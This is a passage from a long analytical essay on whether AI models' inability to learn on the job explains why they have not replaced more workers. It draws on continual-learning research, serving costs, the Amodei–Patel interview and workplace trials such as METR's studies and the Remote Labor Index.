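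In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights directly. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the model received its weights and its graded answers to maths problems, and could run itself to test ideas. It found an internal direction that separated answers it had finished from answers cut off when it ran out of tokens, and weakened that direction. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the model repaired a damaged version of itself. Larger models were better at this.

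The maths result comes from removing a bad habit, not from learning new mathematics. Bad habits matter at work too, and a model that could find the cause of its own repeated mistakes would have one of the abilities Patel admired in his editors. It would still need someone to grade its answers, and it couldn't work out a particular client's preferences from its weights.

### Sutton and Javed's programme

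Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, blame the learning algorithm for forgetting. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that forgetting is "totally curable" with the right one. The first part of his method gives every weight its own step size, which controls how much a correction changes it. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would hardly affect them. In the three-weight model, a tiny step for the first weight and a normal one for the third would preserve the old answer almost perfectly. No choice of step sizes would let the two-weight model learn the new example and keep the old answer, because the new example can change only one of its weights. The method therefore depends on the network having spare features that suit the new example.

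The second part, continual backpropagation, is meant to supply those features. It works like ordinary training but keeps introducing new units with random weights, and training then reveals which of them are useful. This also addresses the loss of plasticity, since the network always has new units to train.

The published evidence comes from much smaller systems than LLMs. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Sutton and his colleagues tested continual backpropagation on image classifiers and simulated walking robots, using networks with millions of weights at most, and focused more on plasticity than on forgetting. Javed said that a model has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge, so developers would have to train a new LLM from scratch to use the full method. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning within the next couple of years. Javed thinks large laboratories are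 unlikely to try this approach, because results would get worse before they got better and they have products to maintain.

O'Neill and Partridge disagree that a system has to learn how to learn. They think evolution gave people a mostly fixed way of storing new memories, so engineers could design a simple rule for AI too. Sutton's claim would be easier to judge if Oak Lab trained a language model with even a billion weights in this way and taught it the same twenty facts.

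### Updates every five hours

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already updates models from their use. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel spoke to three researchers about how this might develop: John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models; and Charlie O'Neill, who led the twenty-fact experiment and heads model training at Baseten. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the conversation, O'Neill said that every five hours Cursor tests a new version of its Composer model on an internal benchmark, releases it if it has improved, and otherwise discards it.

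The weights of Cursor's deployed model change with experience, so it is no longer true that deployed models are always frozen. Javed explained that the model avoids the worst forgetting because Cursor combines data from thousands or millions of users into one large update. An update from a single example would damage what the model already knows.

Combining the data also removes much of what Patel wants a model to learn. If 6,000 programmers prefer short comments and 4,000 prefer long ones, the update favours short ones, and the model may get worse for a firm that needs long ones. Javed said he wants to teach his own version of a model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people". Composer therefore keeps learning about programming but does not necessarily learn any one customer's job.

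An alternative is to make many small updates to a model for one firm. O'Neill reported that supervised fine-tuning and distillation on a model's own answers both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of such updates, meaning that the model loses general abilities it learned earlier. An AI bookkeeper updated every working day would reach 250 updates in a year. RL preserves general abilities better because it changes the weights so little, but for the same reason it can add only a little new knowledge.

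Millidge argued that even a careful update loop might stall, because a base model that developers keep training eventually stops improving and they have to start again with a new one. Schulman described another problem with RL, that models lose variety and reuse the same themes and character names in their stories. That could make them worse at writing the varied practice material that seems to help them retain what they learned earlier. All three expected new versions to come weekly, then daily and eventually hourly, and thought that continual learning would then truly be solved. But hourly versions, like the daily training runs in *AI 2027*, would not by themselves teach a model any one firm's work.

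O'Neill and Partridge consider the problem essentially solved for narrow work. A company that classifies documents can collect examples continuously and retrain whenever the documents change. An employee's work is harder because nobody can list all of its tasks in advance, and the employee may hear an instruction once and have to follow it from then on. They argue that continual learning gets harder the more a model has to know, since each update can disturb more of it, and they predict thousands of specialist models. Baseten sells the tools for training and running such models, so it would profit if their prediction were right.

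The October result on freezing strong directions suggests the opposite, because the method worked better in larger models. Office work also makes specialisation difficult, because a model that processes insurance claims still needs its general abilities to understand an angry email, read a medical report and notice a suspicious date.

### The price of a private copy

If learning a firm's work means changing the whole model, each customer needs its own copy, which is expensive to run. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use one reading to serve many requests at once if they all use the same weights. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a chip that reads 7 terabytes a second can read in 20 milliseconds. A lone user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, and at an assumed rent of $3 an hour, a million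 tokens cost about $17. If 100 users share each reading, the cost falls to about 17 cents, leaving aside the memory each conversation needs.

In August 2026, Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimated that DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model, runs efficiently only when it is producing more than 2,400 sequences of text at once. He put the penalty for someone using a private copy alone at 100 times or more. A large company with thousands of employees and agents could generate enough traffic to fill its own copy, so customised weights would favour big organisations. (Pooled learning, in which a developer merges what all these copies learn, might be harder still.)

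An employer would judge the 100-fold penalty by comparing the final price with a salary. The chip in the example would cost $24 for an eight-hour day, which is very little if the model can do an office worker's job. A leading model that needed 32 such chips would cost $768 a day, more than most office workers earn. The penalty therefore mainly rules out private copies of the largest models for small businesses, rather than all private copies.

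Patel's estimate applies only if a firm's knowledge requires changes to the full set of weights. If adapters are enough, customers can share the main model and add their own small matrices. At 0.4% of the model's size each, adapters for 1,000 firms would take up as much memory as four copies of the model instead of 1,000. The twenty-fact experiment is encouraging because keeping the adapters separate worked about as well as merging them into the model, but a job requires far more than twenty facts.

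### What was on the market by December 2026

Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In August 2025, Amodei had said that Anthropic had some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed. But a year later, Patel was still writing about what would change once continual learning worked, and the agents in October's *Continual Learning Exam* all had frozen weights.

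Some products and tools did update weights by then. Cursor updated Composer and its autocomplete model, Tab, and Google let business customers adapt Gemini with LoRA if they supplied the training data. Hübotter (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, described one open-source coding agent as Claude Code with weight updates. It had over 3,000 stars on GitHub by March. In September, Mind Lab, a Chinese team, introduced a model that it presented as continual learning work. The team wants to make training a model as simple as using one, according to 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026).

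Composer is the most important of these for Patel's second premise because it improves repeatedly from ordinary use, although each update has to serve all of Cursor's customers.

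## Whether skills trained in advance can replace learning on the job

Composer's updates make it better at programming in general, not at any one customer's job. That might be enough for an employer if a model could start work with almost every skill the job requires and pick up the rest by reading. If it is enough, Patel's third premise is false. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that such a model might be possible in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

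### Broad training and a lot of reading

Amodei's case combines broad training with in-context learning. As he remembered it, OpenAI trained GPT-1 on fan fiction, and the model did poorly on other kinds of text. Models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the internet. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices, and it continued the pattern, in effect fitting a line, though it had never seen those figures. He thinks RL is now broadening in the same way, from maths contests to code to many other tasks. On this view, laboratories build practice environments to help models generalise, rather than to cover every skill a worker might need.

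In-context learning would supply whatever is specific to the job. Amodei described it as a little weaker and more short-term than human learning on the job, but said that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. A million tokens is about 770,000 words, which takes 64 hours, or eight full working days, to read at 200 words a minute. But at the rate of the office worker whose six months came to 8.3 million tokens, a million-token window would hold only a new employee's first three weeks, unless somebody had already condensed the material.

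Patel asked when a model would match a video editor with six months' experience in the job. Amodei imagined one that would control a computer, watch the earlier interviews, read what people said about them online, study the history of edits, and ask Patel and his staff questions. It would not need the six months because it would learn mostly from the record previous editors had left. He guessed this was one to three years away, which he called a 50/50 hunch. He said unreliable computer use was one obstacle to such systems.

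Patel answered that many of his tasks involve only text, so computer use can't be the obstacle there. He rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for finding good clips in a transcript, but he had no way to help them improve. The previous June he had rated them five out of ten on his podcast tasks. These are one person's informal ratings, but if they are comparable, the models gained two points in eight months without learning anything about him. This favours Amodei, although the last three points may depend on knowing this particular audience, which general training can't provide.

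Computer use has improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. That autumn, Patel still said GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. But a model that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks may fall short for that reason alone, so his verdict doesn't show that the problem is an inability to learn on the job.

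Amodei thought broad training and context would go a large part of the way toward replacing learning on the job and bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, though he did not claim they would certainly be enough. He also gave continual learning a good chance of being solved within a year or two. His revenue forecast is compatible with Patel's conclusion, because Patel put the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. If AI took over 5% of that work at the same price, it would earn $2.5 trillion, and people would still do the other 95%.

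### The exchange about codebases

Amodei's best evidence came from programming. He told Patel that some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code. When he looked at complaints about Claude Code, the main ones were not that the model didn't know the codebase or hadn't worked at the company for a year.

Patel suggested that this was because programmers have an unusual advantage in the codebase, which acts as an external memory. He didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that Patel was conceding the point. If a model can get everything a person would have had to learn on the job by reading the codebase, he said, it has done in its context window what takes a new engineer six months. Patel said he didn't know how to think about this.

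Patel and Amodei agree that the model works from the codebase, but disagree partly over what to call this. Premise 3 is about substitutes for continual learning. Rereading the code every morning is not continual learning, but it is a substitute if it produces equally good work. Amodei's reply therefore counts against premise 3 wherever a good record exists, though Patel's observation limits how many jobs that covers.

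It also applies within programming, where a codebase contains what the team chose but often not what it tried and rejected. Complaints are also an imperfect guide to what a model lacks, because users complain about whatever is bothering them most. If a new employee kept breaking the build, nobody would mention that he hadn't yet learned which colleague to ask about billing. Users could complain more about inexperience as models stop making more basic mistakes.

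### What other occupations would have to write down

Code is a particularly useful record. The product is text, and it is always current because the software runs on it. Programmers usually save the history of changes, often with a line of explanation, and a newcomer can run the tests to check whether they have misunderstood something. Programmers produce most of this as part of their ordinary work.

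A tax practice comes fairly close to having the material needed to train a model in advance. It has years of ledgers and returns, and the figures have to balance, although a balanced return can still rest on poor judgement. Insurance claims files often give the reasons for a decision, because the customer may challenge it. Video editors record few of their reasons, and account managers rarely record a client's hint over lunch that she is unhappy.

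Many offices now also have chat logs and meeting transcripts, but these are harder to use than a codebase. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which models work on projects that would take several weeks, using thousands of scattered files, including Slack threads, emails and data exports. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and no model reached 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks. Meeting every criterion is a severe standard, since a model that met each of 20 criteria 84% of the time, independently of the others, would also get everything right on only 3% of tasks. But this doesn't explain why every model did badly on those 31 tasks.

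Newer models still have trouble with work that depends on context. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

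A model could fail such tasks because it lacks general skill, because it reads the files badly, or because the files don't contain what it needs. To find out which, researchers could give the same files to an experienced person from outside the organisation. If the outsider also failed, the problem would be missing information, and a smarter model might not help.

Making a better record need not be expensive. If Patel dictated a 30-second reason for each of 40 changes to a video, that would take 20 minutes per video, or 50 hours a year for 150 videos. By comparison, an editor paid $60,000 a year who does half the work of an experienced one for six months costs the business $15,000 in lost output. Qwen did much better on AhaBench after an explained example than after a bare answer, which suggests that the reasons could help a model a great deal.

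But Patel would often not know his reasons, or would give a plausible but wrong one. People also avoid putting frank opinions of clients in writing, and employees may not want to document their own jobs for a machine. AI companies have an incentive to overcome this reluctance. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel expects them to subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions, much as Google gives away search, and perhaps to withhold their best models from firms that refuse.

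### Patel's dilemma

Two months before the interview, Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the laboratories' spending showed how far they were from a humanlike learner. People don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use, but the laboratories were paying a chain of suppliers to build environments in which models practise using a web browser or doing financial modelling in Excel. Patel reasoned that this practice is pointless if models will soon teach themselves such skills on the job, and that AGI is not near if they won't.

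Patel found the same problem in robotics. People need very little practice to operate today's robots by remote control, so he concluded that the hardware is mostly good enough but the learning algorithm is not. Developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to fold laundry. In the longer version of the essay, he quotes Beren Millidge, who compared spending billions on expert examples to building expert systems, programs into which engineers copied specialists' reasoning by hand. Millidge took the need for so much expert help as a sign that models still lacked the core learning ability that an AGI must have, and moved slightly towards expecting AGI later.

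Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher said that image classification was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way and the biologist would have another small task just as specific the next week. He wrote that people do a hundred things a day that require judgement and local knowledge, and that nobody could build a training process for each.

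Training skills in advance is pointless only if a model that learns on the job like a human arrives before the training has paid for itself. If an Excel environment cost $20 million and brought in an extra $5 million a month, it would break even after four months and be a good investment even if a better learner made it obsolete after a year. The developer can also reuse the environment for its next model, whereas a customer who has spent two months teaching a model may have to start again when a new version comes out, unless the lessons carry over.

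Patel anticipated part of this objection. He agreed that it makes sense to train every copy once to use browsers and terminals, but thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to the company.

The other half of the dilemma depends on what counts as AGI, which Patel defined in the same essay as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. Models that can't learn on the job might fall well short of that and still take over a large share of the work. The laboratories' spending is also weak evidence of what they believe about the future. A laboratory might train its models to make PowerPoint slides because consultants will pay for good ones now, and the income helps fund expensive research. Patel reasoned instead that such a laboratory must expect its models to generalise poorly, since an automated AI researcher has no use for a consultant's skill with PowerPoint.

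Laboratories could also use advance training to build an AI researcher, then run many copies of it to work out how to make models learn from experience. In December 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. By autumn 2026, he expected automated AI research to produce superintelligence by 2030, so he had come to take this route seriously.

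### Whether training can teach a model to learn

The dilemma also assumes that training a model in advance and having it learn on the job are separate. Practice on many different tasks might make a model better at picking up the next one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, took this view in an April 2026 interview on the podcast *Unsupervised Learning*, transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. The interviewer remarked that a month earlier continual learning had been all anyone could talk about. New laboratories were starting up to work on it, and some people had left OpenAI to do so.

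Pachocki said the movement left him "a little confused". He said GPT models had been exciting since the GPT-3 paper because they learn to learn in context, and that they are trained with RL to help them do this more efficiently. He agreed that continual learning was the goal, but denied that anyone was neglecting it. He said scaling up pre-training and RL had produced the most progress so far, though there were more ideas and steps to come.

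He gave similar advice to companies wondering whether to train models on their own tasks. RL can improve a model on a specific task with fairly little data, but giving it instructions and examples takes even less, and he expected models to get much better at using them. He wasn't sure that most companies should build their own RL process.

Pachocki and Amodei both run research that depends on scaling, so they would naturally expect it to work, but their claim can be tested. If broad training teaches a model how to learn, a model trained in 1,000 environments should need fewer examples to master an unfamiliar one than an otherwise identical model trained in 100. A higher score on the first attempt would not be enough to show this, since the model could just have known more already. Patel raised a version of this problem with Amodei when he asked why companies were still teaching models to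 use Slack if agents that learn on the job had already emerged.

The evidence so far is not encouraging. Epoch AI had models repeatedly play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little sign that they learned from experience. *Continual Learning Bench* did find gains on other tasks, so models have some ability to learn this way, but the gains don't show that the ability grows with the breadth of training.

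Rising scores on tests of office work can't show whether skills trained in advance can replace learning on the job either. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed three such tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do a whole job. A model can do very well on them without learning how a particular firm works.

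### When a skill repays its training

Even if models stay slow learners, developers can afford to teach them skills that would be absurdly expensive to teach one person. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while each running copy needs only a few dozen. With T for the computing power spent on training and I for the computing power spent on running copies, its simple model of output is

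output ∝ I × Tᶜ

Epoch AI estimates that c is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Doubling I doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. If c is 1, doubling T as well doubles output again, because each copy works more efficiently, so twice the chips produce four times the output. This holds only up to a point, because extra training eventually stops helping.

The formula assumes that there is always more work for additional copies to do. There is for browsing the web, but the biologist has only so many slides, and a thousand copies of a model that knows how her laboratory prepares them would have nothing to look at. For skills like hers, it helps to separate the costs that customers can share from those they can't. If F is the cost of training the general skill, n the number of customers, and a the cost of adapting it to one of them, then

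cost per customer = F/n + a

Suppose the biologist spends two hours a week on macrophages and her time costs $50 an hour. Over a 50-week year, that comes to $5,000. If the laboratory changes its methods after two years, automating the task is worth $10,000 at most. A classifier built only for her might cost $30,000 in labelled images, engineering and checks, so building it would lose $20,000.

Now suppose a company trains a general macrophage model for $3 million and sells it to 2,000 laboratories. Each laboratory pays $1,500 towards the training and spends 20 hours, or $1,000, correcting the model on its own slides. Excluding running costs, each laboratory spends $2,500 and saves $7,500. The company needs at least 334 customers for the training to be worthwhile. The AI researcher at the dinner was therefore right if enough laboratories have the problem and adapting the model is cheap. If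 adaptation took 200 hours, it would cost $10,000 and cancel the whole benefit, however many laboratories bought the model.

Automation is harder to justify financially for Patel's hundred small tasks. If the biologist divided a 40-hour week equally among a hundred tasks, each would take 24 minutes a week and be worth $2,000 over two years. At $2,500 per task, automation would lose money on every one. With an unlimited number of customers, the shared cost per customer would fall to almost nothing, but adaptation would still cost half the benefit.

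Even if copies of an AI consultant pool what they learn, each will still have to learn its own client's habits on the job. Patel also expects diminishing returns from pooling, because the first thousand copies will each learn a lot that is useful to the rest, while the millionth may see nothing important that the others missed.

The startup Engram hopes to make adaptation cheap enough to do for everyone. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders want to train a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that the model holds as much knowledge of the company as an employee of several years does. A supplier might even pay for the adaptation and recover the money later. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel points out that a customer who switched to another model would in effect be firing an employee with months of experience, so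 the supplier could charge a high margin.

For each small task, the biologist might spend one hour, at a cost of $50, explaining to a new technician what to look for, and let the technician ask about doubtful cases. She would not spend 20 hours correcting the technician's work. If a model could learn as much from one hour of explanation, adaptation would cost 2.5% of the benefit instead of half.

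## What workplace use shows about why AI has not replaced more workers

Patel treated the small number of people models had replaced as part of the evidence that models could not learn on the job. But employers may keep their editors and technicians for other reasons, and the employment figures could look the same either way.

### Six explanations for one failed trial

Suppose a firm tries an AI bookkeeper for six months and then goes back to a human one. The table lists six possible reasons, with the evidence that would support each.

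| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| No learning on the job | The agent's work is passable in the first week and no better in the sixth month, by which time a new employee has overtaken it |
| Unreliable computer use | The agent does the job well if a person operates the accounting software for it |
| Weak judgement and self-checking | The agent hands in bad work as finished, and a strict reviewer who knows nothing about the firm can find the faults |
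| Missing access to information | The agent does well from the day the firm connects its bank records and email, without any practice. Before that, an experienced outsider would have failed too |
| Slow adoption | Firms that get as far as using the agent do replace people, and more firms do so each year even if the models stop improving |
| Law and liability | The agent's work is good, but the firm keeps a qualified person to sign it wherever the rules require one |

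Several of these explanations can be true at once. If problems with learning, computer use, judgement and access to information each make the agent fail at 30% of jobs, independently of one another, it completes 0.7⁴, or 24%, of them. Fixing one problem raises that to only 34%, but fixing the last one after the other three are solved raises it from 70% to 100%. The inability to learn on the job could therefore be a minor cause of failure now and the main one in a few years.

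Ryan Greenblatt thought in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was still a minor bottleneck. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he guessed that something other than learning on the job limits AI in most useful tasks. In programming, for example, agents working alone could not match people who had three hours for a task, which he blamed mostly on the models being bad agents or confused. Someone with only three hours has little time to learn on the job either, so a lack of long experience can't explain the gap. Greenblatt also took as evidence for his view that companies had hardly tried to make deployed models learn through RL, presumably because they could get larger improvements more easily elsewhere. He accepted that learning might be the limit in Patel's podcast work.

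### Patel and Amodei on slow adoption

In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel said that "diffusion is cope". Diffusion is economists' term for the spread of a technology, and he meant that people use it as an excuse when a model can't do something. He argued that firms hire people all the time despite the trouble and risk, and that they would take on AI more readily if it worked like an employee. Such an AI could read a company's entire Slack and shared drive in minutes, its copies could share what they knew, and a firm that had vetted one model could hire as many copies of it as it liked.

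Amodei replied by describing how a large company buys Claude Code. A single developer can start using it almost at once, but at a large company the legal department has to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and somebody has to set it up for everyone. The leaders have to decide it is worth, say, $50 million, explain the decision to managers two levels down, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Someone may then have to change security permissions or rewrite an old program that checks code before release. The model could do the rewriting, but a person has to tell it to. Startups therefore adopt such tools many months before a large company that sells food.

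He did not think adoption was slow by historical standards. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but thought that trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two, and conceivably five, after AI became capable of generating it.

Patel's comparison with hiring leaves out that firms are already set up to employ people. They have contracts, references and payrolls, and they can dismiss an employee who leaks a client's data. They have no such routines for AI agents, and a mistake in a model may recur in every copy. A firm could therefore reasonably take longer to adopt its first AI worker than to hire another person.

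But a firm goes through most of these delays only once. They can explain why the food company has no agents yet, but not why a firm that has used agents for a year still employs the same people. Patel's business has no procurement department to slow adoption, and he still hires editors. Patel and Amodei also disagree less than the word "cope" suggests, because Patel accepted that adoption would cause some delay and Amodei agreed that the models of the time were not AGI.

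Even a capable model that companies have fully adopted might not replace many people at first. Amodei distinguished between a model writing 90% of the lines of code, a model doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks, and demand for engineers falling by 90%. Engineers whose old tasks have been automated may find new ones, such as managing AI agents.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Patel also asked why careful studies did not find the gains that programmers reported from coding models. He had in mind METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

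The result fits Patel's argument, since the developers had known their code for years and the AI had not. But bad judgement, or time lost writing instructions and checking answers, could also explain it. Random assignment can show that using AI caused the delay, but not which of AI's weaknesses was responsible.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

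METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. If AI halves the time for three of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 15%, but the trial will show no saving if the developer withholds those three. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also could not say reliably how long each task took.

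If the change among the returning developers is real, it came from better models and harnesses, and perhaps from people getting better at using them, not from models building up years of experience in the repository. Much of the slowdown in the first trial would then have had little to do with the models' inability to learn on the job.

The new developers' results also fit poorly with Patel's argument. Their projects included smaller, newer and less mature ones, which should require less local knowledge. If lacking that knowledge were the main obstacle, AI should have helped these developers more than it helped the returning ones, yet the estimated benefit is smaller. With such wide intervals and so many withheld tasks, however, the difference could easily be spurious.

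Both trials compare a developer who has AI with one who doesn't. A test of learning would compare an agent that has worked in a repository for six months with a copy that has never worked in it. METR's contractor comparison suggests how much that experience helps people, but doesn't measure how much it would help an agent.

### Complaints about tools that forget

In August 2025, NANDA, an MIT project that develops ways for AI agents to work together, published *The GenAI Divide*. The report claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and attributed this mainly to systems that "do not retain feedback, adapt to context, or improve over time". This seemed to show that employers shared Patel's complaint. Fortune (2025) publicised the figure and described a "learning gap" in organisations as well as tools.

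One lawyer in the report had a complaint much like Patel's. Her firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred to draft with ChatGPT. However, she would not rely on ChatGPT for sensitive contracts because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated mistakes she had already corrected.

The 95% failure figure is much weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast pointed out that most of the supposed failures had never run a pilot, and that a quarter of the organisations that ran one had succeeded. A tool counted as a success only if it brought a marked and sustained improvement in productivity or profit. BigDATAwire objected that this standard treats a pilot with smaller benefits as a failure.

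Wiblin also noted that the 5% seems to come from interviews with 52 organisations, so it represents two or three of them. If it was three, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 16%. The report was written by people working on AI agents, and it recommended learning agents as the remedy and listed NANDA among the technologies that would help.

The NANDA report's own findings don't clearly point to learning as the bottleneck either. When NANDA asked about barriers, people most often mentioned reluctance to adopt new tools, followed by concerns about model quality, though the report elsewhere lists model quality among the "myths" about what is holding AI back. Employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. We would expect this gap if firms adopt more slowly than individuals.

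The lawyer preferred ChatGPT to the expensive tool, although the report says ChatGPT did not learn either, and the tool's vendor said it used the same underlying model. She liked ChatGPT because she could steer it until she got what she wanted, so a tool can be very useful without learning anything. Her reluctance to give it sensitive contracts is better evidence for Patel's view, because replacing a lawyer requires more than producing good first drafts.

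Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, relies on usage records instead of opinions. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API, which lets a company's own software call Claude, followed automation patterns, compared with about half of use in the Claude app. Businesses seemed to care less about cost than about what the model could do. Anthropic thought supplying the right context might be a bottleneck in complex work, because some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise to gather the necessary information.

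That supports missing access as the explanation, but access and learning are not always easy to separate. If last year's sales are in a database that Claude can't read, the firm can connect it. But the reason for those sales may be something only a manager knows, which a new employee might learn by working with her for a few months. The Index can't show how common each case is, because it records the tasks people gave to Claude, not the ones they kept for themselves.

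In a later edition, published in March, Anthropic (2026) reported that more experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and were more likely to get successful results. According to PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months did better even after adjusting for the type of task, the model and the country. Some of this difference could be selection, since people who get poor results may stop using Claude. But if users do improve with experience, AI could keep taking over more work for some time even if the models stayed the same.

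### Freelance projects that come with full instructions

Work that requires little local knowledge offers a better test of the rival explanations. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project includes a brief and files with enough information to complete it. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

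Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* excludes projects that require talking with the client or waiting a long time to see whether the work succeeded. Patel's editors learn what he likes from work of that kind. If AI's only weakness were missing local knowledge, it should do very well on the projects that remain.

The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. (Import AI (2026) gave the figure first published for Fable 5, 16.1%.) Even the best agent failed more than four in five projects, although it had all the necessary information. This is the strongest evidence for Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses come first.

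The first agents tested failed in fairly basic ways. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6% of the failures, incomplete work in 35.7%, faulty files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, with some projects failing in more than one way. Some videos were truncated, and some houses changed design from one view to the next, which an architect would notice even on her first day at a new firm.

The newer results show how self-checking and computer use depend on each other. The Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own work, so it added a second agent to review each result as a demanding client would. The first agent revised its work until the reviewer accepted it or the budget ran out, and this improved the results.

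But AI reviewers have limits too. The researchers built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models' work. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people did, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A reviewer has to open the 3D file and look around to discover this, so an agent needs to be able to operate the software to check work made with it.

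The agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. We would expect it to fall if they were failing because they could not learn during a project. The agents could not do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they took only minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

The best score rose more than sixfold in less than a year without any agent getting to know a client. Part of the increase came from better tools and larger budgets, which rose from $30 to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Even newer models have not appeared on the index. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a different test of self-contained professional work, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in late 2026, at 45.9%.

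Learning on the job could still become important. Freelancers on the index had a complete brief because someone had written one, but a good employee doesn't need the boss to do that. Even if agents could complete every project on the index, Patel might still have to explain his audience to them before every video.

### Agents in charge of a café

Some trials leave agents in charge for much longer. Wiblin (2026) describes simulated vending businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers these trials the best attempts so far to measure how much worse models do in messy, real-world work than in clean tests, and says models still struggle with such work. He counts the nature of this gap among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

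In these trials, unlike in the Remote Labor Index, something an agent learns in March can matter in June. But a trial at a single café can't show why the agent managing it fails. If the agent orders too much milk in March and again in June, it may have lost or ignored its note about the first mistake. It may also have entered the wrong quantity on the supplier's website, or the staff may not have told it how much milk was left.

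Researchers could isolate the effect of learning by running the benchmarks' comparison of stateful and stateless agents in real jobs for six months. They might recruit 40 small firms that need a bookkeeper and randomly assign half of them an agent that keeps its notes and any changes to its weights. At the other firms, the harness would restore the original agent every night without resetting the firm's own records. Reviewers would grade the work without knowing which agent had done it.

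The trial would also need some firms with a new human bookkeeper, because if the two agents did equally well, only the bookkeeper's progress would show whether the job offered little to learn or the agent could not learn it. The invented figures below give the share of work that reviewers accept in the first and sixth months.

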